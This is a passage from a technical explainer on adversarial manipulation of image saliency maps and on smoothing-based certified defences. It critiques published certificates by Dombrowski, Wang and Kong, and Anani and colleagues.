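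Averaging also smooths out the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the averaged gradient by at most about $0.8\,G\,\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that noise and softplus have the same effect on a single neuron. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ is $w$ when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. Averaged over noise, it becomes $w$ times the probability that the neuron is on. For a suitable noise distribution $p_\beta$, this equals the gradient of a softplus neuron:

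$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot(x-\eta))\big] = \nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x)$$

The distribution $p_\beta$ is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1.74/\beta$. Softplus with $\beta = 1$ therefore corresponds to noise of about 0.17 for a neuron whose weight vector has length 10, and about 0.35 for one whose weight vector has length 5. Weight lengths vary across a network's neurons, so no single noise level matches one value of $\beta$ exactly. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues only observe that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

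### What smoothing gained in the experiments

Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated images against the ordinary maps. Lowering $\beta$ then recovered the original map for all six explanation methods they studied. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. In 100 targeted attacks of this kind, the smoothed maps mostly ended up less similar to the attacker's target than the unsmoothed maps did, by mean squared error, structural similarity and correlation. The paper shows these results as one point per image and doesn't give an average gain. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing did about equally well, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

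These comparisons measure how closely the manipulated map resembles the attacker's chosen target. A map that doesn't resemble the target may still differ greatly from the original, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide the important pixels. Measuring the adversarial insertion score of the smoothed maps would test for this damage.

### Does the smoothed map still explain the classifier?

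SmoothGrad with signed gradients explains the original classifier, though over a region instead of at one point. β-smoothing explains a different network with the same weights. For example, a neuron with an input of −0.5 is off under ReLU and contributes nothing to the prediction, but under softplus with $\beta = 1$ its slope is 0.38, so its weights still affect the map.

Dombrowski and colleagues note that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps start to look like those from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. A stand-in network can also lose the ability to classify, as Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, which makes its gradient poor evidence about the original network.

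As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of each softplus neuron stops depending on the image. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the gradient map then becomes the same for every image, so no attack can change it, but it also contains no information about the image. A sensible way to choose $\beta$ would be to compute insertion scores on the original network for several values of $\beta$, with and without an attack.

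SmoothGrad's map also depends on whether you take absolute values before or after averaging. In the two-pixel illustration, averaging first gives scores of at most 0.11 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Taking absolute values first gives about 6.4 and 1, because the positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. Both maps are stable, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders. The first pixel can change the output by at most 0.02, so the map that takes absolute values first is wrong about which pixel matters more over any appreciable distance, even though it is stable.

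### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change the map by more than a stated amount. An attack gives only a lower limit on the worst possible damage, and a certificate adds an upper one:

$$D_{\text{found}} \le D_{\max} \le D_{\text{certified}}$$

The usual technique is randomized smoothing. Applied to a saliency map, it works like this:

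1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a fraction of pixels to count as important, say the top 20 per cent.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Compute the saliency map of each copy and mark its top 20 per cent.
4. For each pixel, record the share $p$ of copies in which it was marked.
5. Allow for sampling error, because a finite number of copies only estimates $p$.
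6. Calculate how much $p$ could change if an attacker moved the image.

The last step uses a general inequality. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then

$$p(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image form two overlapping clouds. In the worst case, all the original's copies in which the pixel is marked lie on the side away from the attacked image, and the formula gives the share of the attacked image's copies in which it is still marked. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and a perturbation of length 0.10, a pixel marked in 90 per cent of the original's copies must still be marked in at least 73 per cent of the attacked image's copies. This holds for any network and any method of making the map, because the argument uses only the share of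 copies in which the pixel is marked.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed map, so the user has to see that map. Someone who receives an attacked image can also compute a certificate around it. If the original image lies within the certificate's radius, the smoothed maps of the two images can't differ by more than the certified amount.

### Certifying the overlap of the top pixels

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* gives a lower bound on the top-k intersection. Suppose two pixels have smoothed scores $s$ and $t$, with $s$ the larger. An attack of size $\rho$ might lower the first score and raise the second, so the order is safe if

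$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge t$$

Making this comparison between the pixels ranked 70th and 130th is enough to guarantee that at least 70 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer than 70 stayed, at least 31 new pixels would enter the top 100, and at least one of them would have been ranked 131st or lower. But the first 70 pixels are all certain to stay ahead of that pixel, so they would also be in the top 100, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 70 stayed.

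This takes a lot of computation because many noisy copies are needed to reduce sampling error. With 50 copies, we can be 95 per cent confident that all 150,528 estimated scores are within 0.395 of their true values. Two estimated scores between 0 and 1 would then have to differ by at least 0.79 for us to tell reliably which true score is larger. With 8,192 copies, the margin of error falls to 0.031.

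Even with that many copies, ordinary averaged gradients gave useless guarantees. To fix this, Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the top-ranked values in each noisy copy's map to one and the rest to zero before averaging. This probably helps because a few very large gradients no longer push all the other scores towards zero. The method gave non-trivial guarantees on 64 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, a radius of 0.03 and the top 20 per cent of input values. The published curves show the overlap guaranteed for 60 per cent of the images, so the other 40 per cent had weaker guarantees.

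Another theorem in the paper covers individual input values. If the perturbation is tiny compared with the noise and there are very many copies, any value that ranks in the top 10 per cent in at least half the copies will stay in the top 20 per cent after an attack. This is because only 10 per cent of the values can be in the top 10 per cent of each copy, so fewer than 20 per cent of them can rank that high in more than half the copies.

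### Certifying the angle between two maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the noise evenly from a ball of radius $r$ instead of from a normal distribution. Moving the image by $\varepsilon$ moves the ball, and the two averages share whatever lies in the overlap. If $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, $V_U$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two, and $M$ the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed map, the averaged map $h(x)$ can shift by at most

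$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

From this they derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps:

$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x+\delta)\big) \ge \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}$$

The reported bounds for integrated gradients on ImageNet are 0.26 to 0.30 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The reported computation uses 100,000 samples and takes about 15 seconds per image.

The final step of this proof appears to be wrong. It assumes that the most harmful shift is perpendicular to the map, but a shift that also points slightly backwards turns the map further. If the map has length 1 and the shift has length 0.5, a perpendicular shift gives a cosine of 0.894, while the worst shift gives 0.866. The correct bound from the same premises is

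$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}}$$

and it only exists when $a$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$. A larger shift could reverse the map entirely. Every lower bound that Wang and Kong tabulate for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet is below 0.71, which corresponds to a shift longer than the map itself. None of these figures is therefore a valid guarantee on the basis of this argument.

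In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically no volume, so the two averages are taken over almost entirely different points. With that radius, the corrected argument can give a non-trivial bound only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.012.

Wang and Kong tested their MNIST bounds on 200,000 attacked images for each setting and found no violations, but these failed attacks don't replace the missing proof.

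Their attacks still provide evidence about smoothing in practice. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised the top-k intersection of integrated gradients under attack from 0.47 to 0.53. On a network trained with the IG-NORM penalty, smoothing lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67. Smoothing therefore doesn't always add protection to a network that already has a training-based defence.

### Certifying each pixel

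Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the saliency map as a segmentation, which is an image with a label for each pixel. Each noisy copy labels its top $K$ per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". If more than a share $\tau$ of copies agree on a pixel's label, the method certifies the label, and otherwise it abstains. The radius is

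$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives 0.10. The result shows which parts of the map are secure, whereas an overlap score gives one number for the whole image.

The proof by Anani and colleagues only rules out a majority for the opposite label within the radius. It doesn't guarantee that a certified label stays the same, although they state that it does. If a pixel is labelled important in 75 per cent of copies, that share could fall to 50 per cent at the edge of the radius, and the attacked map might then abstain on the pixel. Anani and colleagues also describe their method as the first to certify individual pixels, although the 2019 theorem on single values already did something similar.

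The study tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. At the input layer, the certificate covered almost no pixels for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, input times gradient or integrated gradients. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. Certifying RISE takes 600,000 runs of the classifier per photograph, because the certificate requires 100 maps and each map requires 6,000 masked images.

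A map can have a high share of certified pixels without being useful. Plain gradient maps computed at the last spatial layer of a convolutional network were almost constant, so they were very easy to certify. But when the researchers put four photographs in a grid, these maps were no better than chance at pointing to the right one. The share also counts pixels certified as unimportant, so a map can score well even if no pixel is certified as important.

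At $\tau = 0.95$, the method certified nothing because 100 copies are too few. If the true share is 95 per cent, all 100 will still agree by chance 0.6 per cent of the time, and 99.9 per cent confidence allows at most 0.1 per cent. More copies would allow stricter certificates.

| Certificate | What it limits | L2 radius | Coverage | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* | Loss of overlap among the top 20% of values | 0.03 | 60% of images reach the plotted guarantee | 8,192 |
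| Wang and Kong | Angle between the two maps | 0.5 to 2 on ImageNet, as published | No valid guarantee at these radii after correcting the proof | 100,000 |
| Anani and colleagues | Change of each pixel's label | 0.10 | Almost no pixels for plain or integrated gradients; most for RISE, then LRP | 100 |

The radii are very small. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one value by a single step in an ordinary image file has an L2 norm of 0.0039. A radius of 0.03 allows this change in 58 of the 150,528 values, and a radius of 0.10 allows it in 650. The L-infinity limit of 8/255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.2. Covering that with $\tau = 0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 18, which would hide the image completely.

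### From a certified map to a certified insertion score

None of these three certificates bounds the insertion score. They limit changes in the ranking, but the score also depends on how the classifier responds to partly restored images. In the earlier bird example, the insertion score would have fallen by half even with a correct certificate guaranteeing an overlap of 95 per cent.

A certificate for individual pixels can do better if one adds an assumption about the classifier. Let $C_k$ be the pixels that are guaranteed to be among the first $k$ batches restored, whatever the attacker does within the radius. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's confidence when only the pixels in $S$ are restored from the original image. The assumption is that adding other pixels to $C_k$ never takes the confidence below $v(C_k)$. The attacked insertion curve must then stay at or above $v(C_k)$ at every recorded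 point. If $a_k$ is the fraction of pixels restored after $k$ batches, the adversarial insertion score satisfies

$$\mathrm{Ins}(x',x) \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} (a_k-a_{k-1})\,\frac{v(C_{k-1})+v(C_k)}{2}$$

A correct guarantee can still be too weak to show that a saliency map remains informative. In the four-patch example, suppose a certificate guarantees only that patch A stays among the first two. The confidence is then at least 0.10 after one patch, 0.60 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.90 at the end, so the score is at least 0.45. The worst ranking the certificate allows scores 0.47. The certificate rules out the reversed ranking, which scored 0.3175, but the guaranteed 0.45 is below the 0.52 of a random ranking.

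The certificates of Anani and colleagues could supply the sets $C_k$, but with a looser threshold. A certified pixel keeps its label in at least half of the noisy copies, so the counting argument above places it within the top $2K$ per cent of the averaged map, not the top $K$ per cent. Certificates at several values of $K$ would also have to hold at the same time.

The assumption about the classifier is harder to justify. In Nieradzik and colleagues' experiments, confidence fell in about a third of insertion steps. Confidence can fall without dropping below $v(C_k)$, so these falls don't directly contradict the assumption, but they are a reason for caution. Testing random sets of extra pixels could expose a violation, but there are far too many sets to test them all.

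One could instead assume a limit on how much any single pixel can change the confidence. This would turn a guaranteed overlap into a bound on the drop in score, but the bound would often be useless. In the bird example, 50 pixels change the confidence by 0.45, so the limit would have to be at least 0.009 per pixel. A limit that high would allow 112 pixels to move the confidence from 0 to 1.

Anani and colleagues tested how the classifier responds when their certified pixels are deleted from unattacked images. At the input layer, deleting the pixels certified for LRP and RISE reduced the classifier's confidence most sharply. At the last spatial layer, deleting those certified for the plain gradient also reduced it sharply, even though the gradient's maps pointed to the right photograph no more often than chance. The researchers suspect that the grid-like pattern of deleted pixels disrupted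 the classifier. A proof that those pixels keep their labels would not explain why the confidence fell.
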